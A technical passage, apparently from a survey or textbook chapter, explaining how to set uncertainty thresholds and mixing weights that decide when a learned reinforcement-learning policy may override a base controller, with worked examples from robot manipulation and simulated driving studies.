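To turn an uncertainty estimate into a decision, the designer must choose a threshold to compare it with. The simplest method is to find a starting value by trial and error, then change it on a fixed schedule. Other methods derive the threshold from recent uncertainty values or from recorded examples.

### An exponential schedule

Dodeja and colleagues lower the threshold of their base-confidence gate according to

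$$\tau = U e^{-\text{step}/\text{rate}}$$

where *U* is the starting threshold, "step" counts the steps of online training, and "rate" is a constant. They call this constant the decay rate, but a larger value means slower decay. It is the number of steps in which the threshold falls to about 37% of its value. With a rate of 500,000, the threshold halves about every 347,000 steps.

The schedule determines when the learned policy can start correcting the base policy in each state. Let *u* be the base policy's uncertainty in some state. It stays constant, because the base policy doesn't train any further. Corrections begin when the threshold has fallen to *u*:

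$$U e^{-\text{step}/\text{rate}} = u \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{step} = \text{rate} \times \ln\frac{U}{u}$$

For the can task with ensemble variance, the team used *U* = 0.2 and a rate of 500,000. A state with *u* = 0.05 therefore passes to the learner after 500,000 × ln 4 ≈ 693,000 steps. Other states follow in order of uncertainty:

| Base policy's uncertainty | Corrections begin after |
|---|---|
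| 0.2 or more | 0 steps |
| 0.1 | 347,000 steps |
| 0.05 | 693,000 steps |
| 0.01 | 1,498,000 steps |
| 0.001 | 2,649,000 steps |

In this formula, doubling the rate doubles every waiting time in the table, whereas doubling *U* adds 347,000 steps to each. A moderate error in *U* therefore has a limited effect. An error of several orders of magnitude is more serious, and it is easy to make when switching to a different uncertainty measure.

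### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

The table gives the values that Dodeja and colleagues used:

| Task and base policy | *U*, distance | Rate, distance | *U*, variance | Rate, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block lifting, Gaussian mixture | 0.000001 | 200,000 | | |
| Can, Gaussian mixture | 0.00002 | 75,000 | | |
| Square nut, Gaussian mixture | 0.00005 | 150,000 | | |
| Kitchen, diffusion | 0.0025 | 200,000 | 0.5 | 200,000 |
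| Can, diffusion | 0.000045 | 400,000 | 0.2 | 500,000 |
| Square nut, diffusion | 0.000045 | 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 750,000 |

For the can task with a diffusion policy, the variance threshold is about 4,400 times the distance threshold. If an engineer switched from variance to distance without changing the constants, a state at distance 0.00001 from the data would not get its first correction for almost 5 million steps. With the opposite mistake, nearly every state would be above the threshold from the first step, and the gate would have almost no effect.

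Even with the same measure and task, the two base policies for the can needed thresholds that differed by a factor of 2 and rates that differed by a factor of 5. Finding such values takes trial runs. These are easy to do in a simulator, but on a real robot each trial with a poor threshold involves the kind of exploration that the threshold is meant to control.

### Decay to zero, to a floor, or not at all

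The team compared three schedules, recording the success rate and the share of steps on which the robot executed the base action unmodified. Decay to zero gave the best and most stable success rate. With a constant threshold, the residual policy could not improve much on the base policy because it could never correct movements the base policy was confident about.

Decaying the threshold to a minimum above zero came in between. Once the threshold reached this minimum, the robot started using more base actions again. Because the threshold was then fixed, the robot must have been spending more time in states where the base policy is confident. Dodeja and colleagues conclude that the best policy stays close to the situations the base policy knows.

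They also varied the speed of decay. When the threshold fell too quickly, the learner explored aggressively and the success rate dropped so low that the learner struggled to recover. When it fell too slowly, learning took longer. Rates between 300,000 and 500,000 performed about equally well. In the example above, with *U* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.05, corrections would start between 416,000 and 693,000 steps across that range, so the method tolerates a fairly imprecise choice of rate. All of these comparisons measure task success, not collisions or damage.

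Under any fixed schedule, corrections begin at the appointed step even if the learned policy is still poor. Dodeja and colleagues suggest that future versions could adjust the decay to the base policy's performance. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) uses performance this way for robots that develop a fault. The controller keeps a moving average of the reward and compares it with the average that the frozen base policy earned on a healthy robot. The gate stays nearly closed while the two averages are similar and opens gradually if the reward stays low. This avoids correcting a base policy that still works, but the gate reacts only after the reward has fallen, which is too late if the first sign of trouble is a broken glass.

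### What decay does to the fallback

Decaying the threshold to zero eventually removes the fallback. With *U* = 0.2 and a decay rate of 500,000, the threshold is 0.027 after a million steps and 0.0037 after two million. By then the robot almost never executes the base action on its own. The schedule can make early training gentler, but it provides no protection afterward. A designer who wants a fallback during deployment has to add a separate gate.

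The direction of change also depends on whose uncertainty the gate measures. A learner-confidence gate lets the learned policy act when its uncertainty is below the threshold, so giving the learner more freedom means raising the threshold. Copying the exponential schedule would end with the base policy in permanent control. The threshold may not need to be raised, though, because the learner's uncertainty should fall with practice, provided the gate is loose enough to allow that practice.

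### Becoming more cautious over time

In 2018, Lütjens and colleagues had a simulated agent seek out uncertainty early in training and avoid it later. Their system has no base policy. At each step, the agent chooses among 11 headings by minimizing a cost:

$$\lambda_v \operatorname{Var}(P) + \lambda_c \operatorname{Mean}(P) + \lambda_g\, t_{\text{goal}}$$

Each network in the ensemble predicts a collision probability *P*, and *t*<sub>goal</sub> is the estimated time to the goal. The weight on the mean of *P* is fixed at 25, and the weight on *t*<sub>goal</sub> is fixed at 2. The weight on the variance of *P*, λ<sub>v</sub>, increases linearly from −50,000 to 200.

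A negative weight rewards disagreement. At −50,000, a variance of only 0.001 lowers the cost by 50, twice the penalty for a certain collision. At the final weight of 200, a variance of 0.1 adds 20, almost as much as a certain collision. The weight stays negative for the first 99.6% of its rise, so the agent favors uncertain actions for nearly the whole schedule.

The team wanted to stop the agent from settling on a bad policy too soon. In the harder of two tests, an obstacle stood close to the starting point, between the agent and its goal. The untrained networks could not yet predict collisions, so the agent, trying to reach the goal quickly, went straight into the obstacle. With a constant weight, training settled on a policy that collided in 80% of runs. The rising weight made the agent try other directions, and it ended up colliding less often. When the obstacle was farther away, both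 versions learned to avoid nearly all collisions.

When the team added sensor noise or hid the obstacle's position or velocity after training, the cautious agent also collided less often than one that ignored variance. When observations went missing at random, the two did about equally well. But caution didn't help in every new situation. The agent had trained with obstacles that cooperated in avoiding collisions, and its uncertainty barely rose when it met ones that didn't.

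These studies measure harm directly by counting collisions. But the networks learned to predict collisions from ones the agent had, and seeking uncertainty early in training would be reckless with a real vehicle. The two schedules therefore suit different purposes. Dodeja and colleagues' schedule starts cautiously and ends with no uncertainty check, while Lütjens and colleagues' schedule takes more risk at first and ends with an agent that avoids what it doesn't know.

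### Thresholds that follow recent uncertainty

Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, avoid both a hand-tuned starting value and a schedule. Their gate stores recent uncertainty values in a rolling buffer and sets the threshold at a fixed percentile β of them:

$$\tau_t = \text{percentile}_{\beta}\big(\{u_{t'} : t' < t\}\big)$$

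If β is 90, the base policy takes over when the current uncertainty is higher than 90% of the recent values. This threshold adjusts to changes in the scale of critic disagreement. If all the uncertainties grow tenfold because the critics' predictions have grown, the threshold grows tenfold too and the decisions stay the same.

However, a percentile threshold picks out the most uncertain steps, which may not be the dangerous ones. On an empty road that the agent knows perfectly, about 10% of steps still trigger the fallback. If traffic suddenly becomes chaotic and 40% of steps are dangerous, the fallback triggers much more often at first, but the share returns to about 10% once the buffer has filled with high uncertainty values, even if the danger continues.

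### Learning to cross intersections with advice

Abouelazm and colleagues tested their gate in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the car had to cross junctions without traffic lights or signs. The learned policy received camera images, laser measurements and the car's motion. It chose only the acceleration, while a separate controller steered. The base policy was CARLA's own rule-based driver, called the expert in the study.

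This is a learner-confidence gate with separate thresholds for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The base policy takes over if either exceeds its threshold. The learner has an ensemble of prediction heads, each of which predicts a range of possible returns for every action. Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between the heads, and aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of the bad outcomes they predict for the chosen action.

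Switching to the base policy when aleatoric uncertainty is high makes sense at a blind junction, because a hidden car may be coming no matter how often the agent has driven there. But the base policy in this study knew the position of every vehicle, including hidden ones. An ordinary controller that sees only what the learner sees would be less useful there.

Once the gate triggers, the base policy drives for a fixed number of steps, called the commitment period. The learner must then drive alone for a cooldown period. If each period lasts five steps, the base policy can drive at most half of the time. The two periods are meant to show the learner complete manoeuvres without letting it become dependent on the base policy. However, the cooldown makes the system less safe, because the base policy cannot take over even if the car is in serious trouble.

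The study also varied the advice budget, the share of training during which the learner could get help. The table shows how often the trained policy crossed the junction successfully at 75% and 100% of the maximum traffic density. The first row shows results for the same learning algorithm without advice. The learners in the other rows measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the heads disagreed about the average of the worst outcomes, which generally worked better than comparing the heads' full ranges. Each figure is a mean and standard deviation over three training seeds with three evaluation runs each.

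| Commitment / cooldown | Budget | Success, 75% density | Success, 100% density |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | | 67.0 ± 5.4% | 55.3 ± 6.5% |
| 1 / 1 steps | 50% | 67.3 ± 4.3% | 52.7 ± 5.6% |
| 5 / 5 steps | 25% | 69.4 ± 5.3% | 57.7 ± 8.6% |
| 5 / 5 steps | 50% | 73.5 ± 4.8% | 60.7 ± 2.7% |
| 5 / 5 steps | 75% | 64.2 ± 3.8% | 47.1 ± 3.8% |
| 10 / 10 steps | 50% | 69.6 ± 8.8% | 59.3 ± 9.7% |
| 20 / 10 steps | 50% | 71.2 ± 5.4% | 60.0 ± 3.3% |
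| 10 / 20 steps | 50% | 65.9 ± 7.3% | 53.4 ± 7.5% |

The best of many settings beat the learner without advice by 5 to 7 percentage points. The true gain may well be smaller, because this one is about the size of the standard deviations and comes from picking the best result. The harm from too much advice is clearer. With an advice budget of 75%, success in the densest traffic was 13.6 points lower than with 50%, and 8.2 points lower than with no advice. Single-step advice brought no clear benefit.

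The team also tried ending a commitment period early. At each step, they estimated the probability that the learner's preferred action was better than the base policy's, and the learner took over if this probability exceeded a bar that fell as the period went on. The probability is always at least 50% because the learner prefers the action with the highest estimate. If the bar starts at 90% and falls by a tenth of its value per step, it drops below 50% after six steps, and the learner then takes over regardless of what the critic predicts. Early stopping made little difference at a budget of 50%. At 75%, it raised success from 64.2% to 72.1% in the lighter traffic and from 47.1% to 59.3% in the denser traffic, presumably by limiting the excess advice.

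All of these evaluations took place after training, with the base policy switched off, so they measure how well the car drives once trained, not how many accidents happened while it was learning. The failure rate combines collisions, leaving the road and running out of time, so it isn't a pure measure of harm.

In a last test, the team added a simple fallback to the trained policy, which made the car brake to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. This threshold stayed fixed while the car drove. The success rate rose from 73.5% to 76.1% in the lighter traffic and from 60.7% to 67.2% in the densest. The car can't have achieved this just by standing still, because running out of time counts as a failure.

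### Conformal calibration

A percentile of past uncertainty measures how unusual a value is, but it guarantees nothing about errors. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee by choosing the threshold from examples with known answers. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses it to decide when a robot arm should act by itself.

Their robot samples ten possible plans from its base policy, and a learned model predicts what each would lead to. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and estimates the probability that each is what the user asked for, along with a probability for "none of these". The robot keeps every option whose probability is high enough. If a single plan is left, the robot executes it. If several options are left, it asks the user a question, and if only "none of these" is left, it asks a person to take control.

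To set the cut-off, the team recorded 80 combinations of a starting scene and an instruction, and people marked the correct options. Each example gets a score, which is 1 minus the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option during the task. A high score therefore means that the model nearly missed a correct answer. For a target of 1 − ε = 85% and *N* = 80 examples, the threshold on the score is the *k*-th smallest, where

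$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil = \lceil 81 \times 0.85 \rceil = 69$$

If a new task comes from the same source as the 80 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 81 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is among the lowest 69 is therefore 69/81, or about 85.2%. This means the robot keeps all the correct options in at least 85% of tasks, however poor the model's probabilities are, though it asks more questions when they are poor.

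The extra 1 in the formula corrects for the limited number of examples. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects robot failures with a threshold that varies during a task, omits this correction and so describes its error level as approximate. The effect is small with 80 examples. Without the correction, the threshold would be the 68th score and the guarantee would fall to 84%.

With their preferred way of questioning the model, Yuan and colleagues reached the 85% target in simulation and on two real tasks. Their robot also needed less human help than one that asked for it whenever an ensemble of policies disagreed too much. People had to intervene on 6% of steps instead of 16% when the robot was placing a cup, and on 5% instead of 26% when it was inserting a block. These figures measure human effort, not harm, and count each question to the user as a single step.

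### What the coverage promise requires

The calibration examples and the new tasks must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive steps of one run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the last. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat a whole run as one example and take the lowest probability over the entire task.

Changing the policy also breaks the guarantee, so they recalibrate after training their robot on new corrections. This is a serious problem for a gate in online training, where the learned policy changes constantly. A frozen base policy reduces the problem because its uncertainty in a given state stays the same. But the learned policy still influences which states the robot reaches, so old calibration examples gradually become unrepresentative.

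The promise is also an average. Coverage of 85% could mean 95% on easy tasks and 75% on hard ones. And strict promises need a lot of data. The formula only works if *k* is no larger than *N*, which requires

$$N \ge \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

A 95% guarantee requires 19 examples, a 99% guarantee requires 99, and a 99.9% guarantee requires 999. If each example is a complete run on a real robot, collecting enough of them to give a guarantee about very rare accidents is impractical.

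### False alarms and missed dangers

The guarantee depends on which examples are used for calibration. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calibrates a threshold on the disagreement among an ensemble of dynamics models. When disagreement exceeds the threshold, the system treats the predicted situation as a potential failure, and a learned safety policy takes over before the robot gets there. Unfamiliar examples are hard to collect in advance, so all of the calibration data is familiar. The calibration therefore guarantees that most familiar situations will fall below the threshold, which limits false alarms but does not limit how many dangerous situations also fall below it.

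A test with a simulated car shows how much the threshold's exact value can matter. The training data contained only safe drives, and the team could calculate which states were truly safe.

| Threshold | Safe states recognized | Unsafe states recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| Higher by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
| Lower by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |

Setting the threshold too high was far worse than setting it too low by the same amount, because the high setting let more than half of the unsafe states pass as safe. The calibrated threshold did well at both catching unsafe states and passing safe ones, but in this test every unsafe region was also unfamiliar. If the data had included dangerous driving, low disagreement wouldn't have meant that a state was safe.

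In a harder simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without the top one falling off. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a safety filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with the calibrated filter. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. A toppled stack is a physical accident, so this is good evidence that calibrated uncertainty can reduce harm. Seo and colleagues note, however, that the guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar situations, not the safety of the whole system.

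A designer can instead calibrate a direct prediction of failure. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a fallback controller takes over when the predicted probability that the robot's planned movement will spill a bottle exceeds a cut-off set by conformal prediction. Guaranteeing that a gate catches 95% of failures would require at least 19 recorded failures. A simulator can supply them, but the guarantee then holds only for failures that look like the simulated ones.

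Missed errors add up over a task. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) analyses a gate that hands control to an expert when the robot's uncertainty is above a threshold. If the gated robot and the expert start from the same state, they can't diverge on steps where the expert acts, so only the steps that the robot takes by itself add risk. If each of 200 such steps has at most a 0.1% chance of leading somewhere the expert wouldn't have gone, the robot's failure risk is at most 20 percentage points above the expert's. The paper proves that the robot's risk is close to the expert's if the robot acts mainly when its uncertainty is low and that uncertainty accurately predicts its errors. Lowering the threshold achieves the first condition but doesn't make the uncertainty a better predictor of errors.

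### Adjusting the threshold to observed errors

Adaptive conformal methods drop the assumption that the data is exchangeable and change the threshold whenever predictions turn out wrong. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies one to a gate that predicts how safe the next action is. The ordinary policy may act only if the predicted safety of its next action, minus an error margin, is above a fixed level. Otherwise, a learned safety policy acts.

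The margin comes from the record of how much the gate has overestimated safety so far. If the current error level is α<sub>t</sub>, the margin is large enough to cover a share 1 − α<sub>t</sub> of past overestimates. After each step, the level changes to

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the last overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With the study's values, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers the level by 0.04 and widens the margin. A correct step raises the level by 0.01. Four correct steps therefore balance one error, which keeps the long-run error rate at 20%.

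This holds for any sequence of events, but only in the long run. If the level starts at 0.2, the error rate after *T* steps can differ from the target by up to 17/*T*, which is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 34 points after 50. The gate also becomes more cautious only after errors have happened, because errors drive the adjustment. The method therefore suits a car that can survive a few near misses better than a robot that could break a glass by dropping it once.

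Huriot and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles, using camera images. Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, the averages were:

| Gate | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive gate with α = 0.2 cut unsafe steps by about three quarters compared with the fixed threshold, and the car reached about as many goals. With either gate, the car reached roughly 80% fewer goals than without one. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety function rates it as unsafe. The gate uses the same function, so dangers that the function fails to detect are also missing from the results.

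Many gated systems find out about their errors only occasionally, for example when an expert takes over and shows what the right action would have been. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, extend the idea to this case. They adjust the width *q* of a range around the robot's predicted action. At each step, the change in *q* is

$$\Delta q = \begin{cases} +\gamma\,(1-\alpha)/p & \text{if the expert's action is seen outside the range} \\ -\gamma\,\alpha/p & \text{if it is seen inside the range} \\ 0 & \text{if the robot doesn't see it.} \end{cases}$$

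Here *p* is the probability of seeing the expert's action at that step, γ is a step size, and α is again the target error rate. If the robot sees one in ten of the expert's actions, each counts ten times as much. When the range gets too wide, the robot asks for help.

In tests with a simulated and a real arm, the expert sometimes changed strategy after the robot's initial training, for instance by wiping a board in zigzags instead of straight lines. The range widened and the robot asked for more help than one that relied on ensemble disagreement. An ensemble trained on the old demonstrations cannot detect such a change until someone retrains it. However, the method needs some chance of feedback in every situation. If the expert never acts where the robot is confident, *p* is zero there and confident mistakes go uncorrected. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues also note that real robots run for a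 limited time, while the guarantee is about the long run.

### Limiting the change in behaviour

The threshold can also apply to how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the old one's. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy π<sub>0</sub> and a new policy π, and limit how much more often the new one may choose any action:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid s) \propto \min\big(\pi(a \mid s),\ \beta\, \pi_0(a \mid s)\big)$$

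Suppose a dishwasher robot's safe policy moves slowly 90% of the time and fast 10%, while the new policy moves slowly 20% and fast 80%. With β = 8, the limit has no effect and the robot follows the new policy. With β = 2, the terms for slow and fast are both 0.2, so the robot moves fast half of the time. With β = 0.2, the terms are 0.18 and 0.02, a 9-to-1 ratio, so the robot follows the safe policy.

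Conformal calibration then sets β. It estimates the harm at each β from recorded actions of the safe policy and whether each caused harm, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often. Starting from the most cautious value, the method raises β until the estimate, plus an allowance for the limited data, would exceed the user's limit.

This method lets the user set a tolerable rate of harm directly, which is closer to what a designer wants than setting an uncertainty threshold. It works from the first deployment, and caution can also improve performance. In a simulated task of designing molecule-like sequences, more than 80% of the proposals became unusable without a limit. Moderate limits gave slightly better final designs, probably because the program wasted fewer trials.

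The guarantee has demanding conditions, though. The starting policy must already meet the harm limit, the program must be able to calculate each policy's probability of choosing each action, and the mix of situations must stay the same. The last condition is reasonable for separate questions or designs, but a robot's next situation depends on its last action, so a faster policy will soon reach states missing from the safe policy's recordings. The guarantee holds on average over situations, with a small extra term if β depends strongly on individual recordings.

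## Mixing the two policies and training a learner that shares control

However carefully a designer sets the threshold, a gate switches abruptly from one policy's action to the other's. A system can instead execute a weighted average of the two actions and let the weight follow the uncertainty:

$$a = (1-\lambda)\, a_b + \lambda\, a_{\pi}$$

Here *a*<sub>b</sub> is the base action, *a*<sub>π</sub> is the learned policy's action, and λ is the learned policy's weight, between 0 and 1. The base policy acts alone at λ = 0, and the learned policy acts alone at λ = 1. When a residual correction is added instead, the base action always keeps its full strength, so the base controller may counteract the correction as if it were a disturbance.

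### A weight that follows uncertainty

CHEQ, the method of Cramer and colleagues, sets the weight from the standard deviation *u* of five critics' predictions. The weight for the next step is

$$\lambda = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max} & \text{if } u < u_{\min} \\[4pt] \lambda_{\min} + \dfrac{u_{\max} - u}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\,(\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min}) & \text{if } u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max} \\[4pt] \lambda_{\min} & \text{if } u > u_{\max} \end{cases}$$

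For a simulated race car, they used uncertainty limits of 0.03 and 0.15 and weights from 0.2 to 1. An uncertainty of 0.09 lies exactly halfway between the limits, so

$$\lambda = 0.2 + \frac{0.15 - 0.09}{0.15 - 0.03} \times 0.8 = 0.6$$

If the base policy outputs a throttle of 0.2 and the learned policy outputs 0.7, the car's throttle is set to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5. If the uncertainty then rises to 0.10, the throttle falls to about 0.47. A learner-confidence gate with a threshold between the earlier uncertainty and 0.10 would have cut the throttle from 0.7 to 0.2.

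In CHEQ, the learned policy always contributes at least a fifth of the executed action (a minimum weight of 0.2), even when the critics disagree most. A designer could set the minimum to zero, but the learner would then get no evidence about its own actions in the most uncertain states.

CHEQ also depends on the critics staying different. It trains them with the same method as REDQ, whose critics became almost identical within about fifteen training steps in the test described earlier. If CHEQ's critics did the same, the weight would jump to 1 before the learner had learned anything. To prevent this, CHEQ trains each critic on a random 80% of the steps. In the racing experiments, the weights were spread almost evenly over their range at first and moved slowly towards 1, so the critics evidently didn't become almost identical straight away.

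### When the average is worse than either action

Averaging different actions can steer straight at an obstacle, as in the earlier example with five policies. Suppose a car's base policy steers left (−1), its learned policy steers right (+1), and the car needs a steering value of at least 0.5 in one direction to get past. The average is

$$a = (1-\lambda)(-1) + \lambda(+1) = 2\lambda - 1$$

The car passes safely on the left if λ is at most 0.25 and on the right if λ is at least 0.75. It hits the obstacle at any weight in between, although either policy alone would avoid it. A weight that climbs from 0.2 to 1 as the learner gains confidence has to cross this range.

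A hard gate avoids the problem if it stays with one policy until the car is past. If it alternates between left and right at every step, the car also heads for the middle. Averaging is harmless when every action between two safe actions is safe, as when both policies brake, one a little harder than the other.

The learned policy can sometimes adapt. At a weight of 0.6, it can push the car right against the base policy by at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which isn't enough, so it does better by steering left as well. But it can learn this only if its training accounts for the mixing.

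### Two earlier ways to set the weight

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, set the weight from the critic's most recent mistake. Their method, CORE, uses the temporal-difference error δ, which is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation on the step just taken. In the notation used here, the learned policy's weight is

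$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+m}, \qquad m = m_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-C|\delta|}\right)$$

where *C* and *m*<sub>max</sub> are constants. With *m*<sub>max</sub> = 7, the weight is 1 when the error is zero and approaches 1/8 when it is very large.

A single error is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. In a state with random outcomes, it stays large however much the agent trains. In a task with sparse rewards, it can also be small by accident. A critic that predicts zero everywhere makes no error until the first reward arrives, so the formula would rate it as completely reliable.

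Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the differences between training runs, which can succeed or fail depending on the random seed. They prove that mixing multiplies the variance from policy updates by λ², so a weight of 0.2 leaves 1/25 of it. But mixing also biases the executed policy towards the base policy. Even after the learner has found the best policy, the executed policy can be up to 1 − λ (here 80%) as far from it as the base policy is.

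Small weights nevertheless did well in the tests. The best fixed weight was about 0.2 for balancing a pole on a cart and about 0.17 for controlling one car in a line of five, a task that used recordings from a public road. The driving score combined fuel use with penalties for collisions and near-collisions, so it doesn't show how many crashes each weight caused.

Cheng and colleagues also prove a stability result for base controllers that tolerate disturbances. They treat the learned policy's deviation from the base action as one more disturbance. If that deviation and the errors in the controller's model are both limited, the system stays within a bounded region, which shrinks as the base policy gets more weight. On the cart, the largest deviation from the balanced position during training also shrank as the base policy got more weight, although the controller's model had the masses and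 lengths wrong by about 60%.

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, represent each policy's action as a normal distribution and multiply the two distributions. The mean of the product is again a weighted average, and the learned policy's weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_{\pi}^2}$$

where σ<sub>b</sub> and σ<sub>π</sub> are the standard deviations of the base and learned actions. The second comes from an ensemble of ten learned policies. If σ<sub>b</sub> is 1 and σ<sub>π</sub> is 2, the learned policy's weight is 0.2. If practice reduces σ<sub>π</sub> to 0.5, the weight rises to 0.8.

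The formula ignores how far apart the two actions are. In the obstacle example, suppose each policy has a standard deviation of 0.5. The product then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.25}{0.25 + 0.25}} \approx 0.35$$

The combined policy heads straight for the obstacle and appears more confident than either of its parts.

A hand-written controller usually has no standard deviation, so the designer has to choose one, and the choice works much like a threshold. In a navigation task, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. The learner failed with smaller values because almost all the data came from the controller's actions, and it failed with larger values because the controller gave too little guidance.

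Over ten random seeds, the learned policy's final return was 116% higher than the controller's in navigation and 282% higher in a robot-arm reaching task. Ordinary residual learning improved on the controller by 95% and 110%. Rana and colleagues also recorded collisions in one navigation experiment with a fixed start and goal. Their method had none during training, while the other methods that used the controller all had several. Collision counts measure harm directly, but these cover only one route. The protection also depended on the controller. A simpler controller that drove straight at the goal still helped the agent learn, but it couldn't keep the robot safe because it didn't avoid obstacles.

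### Proposing one action and seeing the result of another

When control is shared, the learned policy proposes one action and the environment responds to another, so the designer has to decide which action the learner should train on.

With a hard gate that replaces whole actions, an off-policy learner can reasonably train on the executed action, because the environment receives the learned policy's proposed action unchanged whenever that policy is in control. With mixing, the proposed action is always altered until the learned policy's weight reaches 1.

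Cramer and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated cart that must balance a pole. They deliberately chose a bad base policy that always pushes the cart left. In the first test, each policy had a fixed weight of 0.5. When the pole is upright and the cart is still, the best force to apply is zero, but the base policy still pushes left with a force we can call −1.

A learner trained on executed actions finds out that zero force is best, so it proposes zero. The cart then receives

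$$0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 0 = -0.5$$

and the pole falls. The learner can't correct this, because its training treats its proposals as if they reached the cart unmixed. A learner trained on its own proposals finds out instead that proposing +1 keeps the pole upright, since the two pushes cancel. In the experiment, the learner trained on executed actions failed and the one trained on its own proposals succeeded.

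In the second test, the weight rose steadily from 0 to 1 during training. To cancel the base policy's push, the learned policy now has to propose

$$a_{\pi} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which is +1 at a weight of 0.5, +0.25 at 0.8 and zero at 1. The right proposal for the same state keeps changing, and old transitions in the replay buffer contradict new ones. Training on proposals was no longer enough, and both of the earlier learners failed.

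Giving the learner the weight as an input solves this problem. The policy chooses its action from *s* and λ, and the critic predicts *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>π</sub>, λ). Transitions recorded at different weights no longer conflict, because λ distinguishes them. This was the only learner that succeeded in both tests, and CHEQ is built on it. The critics' disagreement also becomes more informative. Their estimates may be similar for a proposal that gets a weight of 0.3 but differ for the same proposal at 0.9.

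The extra input gives the policy more to learn, since it needs experience at every weight it will use. The example is also extreme, because few designers would use a base policy that always pushes left. If the base action is close to the best one, mixing distorts the learned policy's proposal much less.

### A critic that scores the executed action

Dodeja and colleagues do train their critic on executed actions, yet their residual learner doesn't make the cart-pole mistake. The difference is in how they update the policy. They store the base action alongside the executed one and add it back before asking the critic for a score. Leaving out the terms that encourage exploration, the policy learns to maximize

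$$Q(s,\, a_b + a_r)$$

where *a*<sub>r</sub> is the correction. The same approach would work on the cart. A learner that maximizes the critic's score for 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5*a*<sub>π</sub> soon finds that *a*<sub>π</sub> should be +1. So a critic can safely score executed actions if the policy update includes the step that turns a proposal into an executed action.

Dodeja and colleagues chose this critic because their base policies choose actions partly at random. The original residual methods use a critic *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>r</sub>) that takes only the state and the correction as input, which works if the state determines the base action.

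Suppose a gripper has to move exactly 1 cm to line up with a nut, and the base policy proposes 0.6 cm half of the time and 1 cm the other half. A correction of 0.4 cm succeeds in the first case and overshoots to 1.4 cm in the second. A critic given only the correction therefore predicts a 50% chance of success, while a critic given the combined movement learns that 1 cm succeeds and 1.4 cm fails. The second critic can also use both 0.6 + 0.4 and 1 + 0 as examples of the same movement.

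Policy Decorator already used a combined-action critic, but Dodeja and colleagues tested how much it matters. They compared it with a critic that was given only the corrections, using the block-lifting task without an uncertainty gate and measuring task success. With a random base policy, only the combined-action critic learned effectively. With a deterministic base policy, both worked.

The new critic solves only part of the gripper's problem. The residual policy still receives only the state. Its input doesn't show whether the base policy has just proposed 0.6 cm or 1 cm, so it can't reliably choose the right correction. ResiP, a related method, adds the base action to the learner's input.

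The gate adds a further mismatch. When it blocks a correction, the executed action is simply the base action, and the critic can learn from that step like any other. But in calculating the value of the next state, the critic's target always adds the correction, even where the gate would block it:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',\, a'_b + a'_r)$$

Early in training, the critic therefore estimates the return of a policy that applies its corrections everywhere, while the robot applies them only in some states. The mismatch disappears as the threshold decays to zero. With a permanent gate, it would remain unless the designer also applied the gate when calculating the target. A learner can also train in a simulation that ends whenever the fallback takes over.

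### CHEQ on the racetrack

Cramer and colleagues tested CHEQ on a simulated racing task in which driving fast means staying close to the point where the tyres lose grip. The base policy follows the centre line of the track at a cautious speed. They trained each method with ten random seeds for 1.5 million steps and counted a failure whenever the car left the track. Many studies of shared control don't report such a direct measure of accidents during training.

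The experiments tested two versions of CHEQ. One updated its networks once per step, like SAC (soft actor-critic), the standard algorithm CHEQ builds on. The other made 20 updates per step to learn more from each transition.

With fixed weights, more speed meant less safety. With a weight of 0.5, the car left the track less often than with the single-update version of CHEQ, but its return was much lower. A weight of 0.7 gave a higher return but more failures. The single-update version reached about the same final return as SAC without a base policy, with far fewer failures during training.

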